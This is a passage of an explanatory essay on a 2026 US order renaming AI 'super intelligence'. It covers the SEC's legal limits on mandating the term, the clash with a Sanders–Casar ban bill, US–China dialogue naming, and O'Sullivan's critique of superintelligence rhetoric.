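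The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes what the SEC could do. The SEC's staff could issue guidance and question companies whose filings use the old term. One of the agency's statutes also lets it define terms and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of what the change would cost companies. Companies could challenge the requirement in court as compelled speech.

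They might well win. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic, cites a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC cannot force companies to use particular wording. It also reports that a former head of the SEC's investment management division thinks the agency could not secure compliance even if it used all its powers.

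A mandate would also fit poorly with the SEC's job of protecting investors from misleading statements. Suppose a bank uses a program to sort loan documents, and the SEC requires the bank to report that it "relies on super intelligence". The statement would be accurate under the government's definition, but an investor who knew only the older meaning could reasonably conclude that the bank had something far more valuable or dangerous than a document sorter.

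According to 72news.ru, the word is more likely to become a test of loyalty. In October, Trump posted that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". If speakers choose between "AI" and "SI" to show their politics, listeners learn nothing about the machine from the choice.

### Encouraging it and banning it in the same week

Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence came in the same UN speech that announced the new name. The next day, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban it. The two policies sound like exact opposites, but they concern different things:

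| Policy | If the word means any AI | If the word has the bill's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage superintelligence | Support AI in general, including spam filters | Support AI that exceeds humans across most domains or could destroy humanity |
| Ban superintelligence | Outlaw AI in general, including spam filters | Outlaw AI that exceeds humans across most domains or could destroy humanity |

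Trump proposed the policy at the top left, and Sanders and Casar proposed the one at the bottom right. A person could support both, just as a government can promote the chemical industry and ban nerve gas. But Casar answered Trump as though they meant the same thing by the word. According to Common Dreams, he said experts warn that superintelligence could kill countless people, and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it."

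This was partly fair to Trump. He promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", and that promise included the systems the bill would ban unless he made an exception for them. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", but he also said that the government would monitor it and could use existing law enforcement powers. The two sides do disagree about whether the most capable AI needs new legal limits, but they could have argued about that more clearly using different terms.

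The confusion extends to diplomacy. At the Security Council on September 23, Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". Delegates who knew the government's new usage would have understood this as a refusal to let an international body regulate AI, while those who knew only Bostrom's would have thought he was rejecting international control of machines that could overpower the United States.

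Two days later the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under the order's definition the two names mean the same thing, so the difference need not hinder talks, but it would matter in a treaty. If the English text limited "super intelligence" and the Chinese text used the ordinary word for AI, each government could later claim that the treaty covered whichever systems suited it.

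### Is the confusion deliberate?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence serves the people who build AI. He observes that Altman and Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology they warn about. He argues that such warnings make company leaders look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power. In his view, the warnings also draw politicians' attention away from present harms, such as the algorithmic monitoring of warehouse workers, and towards whether a future machine might kill everyone.

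The word's loose meaning could help companies in the same way. An executive can tell investors that superintelligence will transform the whole economy, and tell customers that it is an assistant in their glasses. If the transformation doesn't come, the company can still point to the assistant and claim that it kept its promise.

But people can benefit from a word's vagueness without having caused it. Good and Bostrom had no AI to sell when they wrote their definitions, and those definitions already differed. Campaigners who want a ban use the word just as loosely in the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks governments to stop the companies from carrying out their plans. An executive who warns about AI while building it may sincerely think that someone will build it anyway and that his company would be more careful.

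O'Sullivan's own examples also count against his claim that fear of superintelligence brings its builders minimal regulation. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its most forceful duties on the developers of the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. Both examples do support his complaint that governments neglect present harms.

Trump has said publicly that he thinks the new name sounds better. The Straits Times describes the order as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image, which would be a reason to rename AI but not a reason to be vague. Three days before his UN speech, he asked his followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. Any of these would have flattered the technology just as well without reusing a term that already had another meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) called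 the new name "an existing term of art", and Common Dreams wrote that Trump seemed unaware of this.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* mentions the order alongside one from August that renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in federal documents. Canadians objected to that change, but it caused less confusion because everyone knew which lake Trump meant and no other lake had the new name. But "super intelligence" was already in use for something that nobody had yet built and whose description people still disputed.

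Someone who wanted to keep the word vague would also have little reason to order a legal definition of it within 60 days. The administration's intentions will be easier to judge by whether it publishes the draft and whether an inspector could use the definition to distinguish a superintelligence from ordinary AI software.
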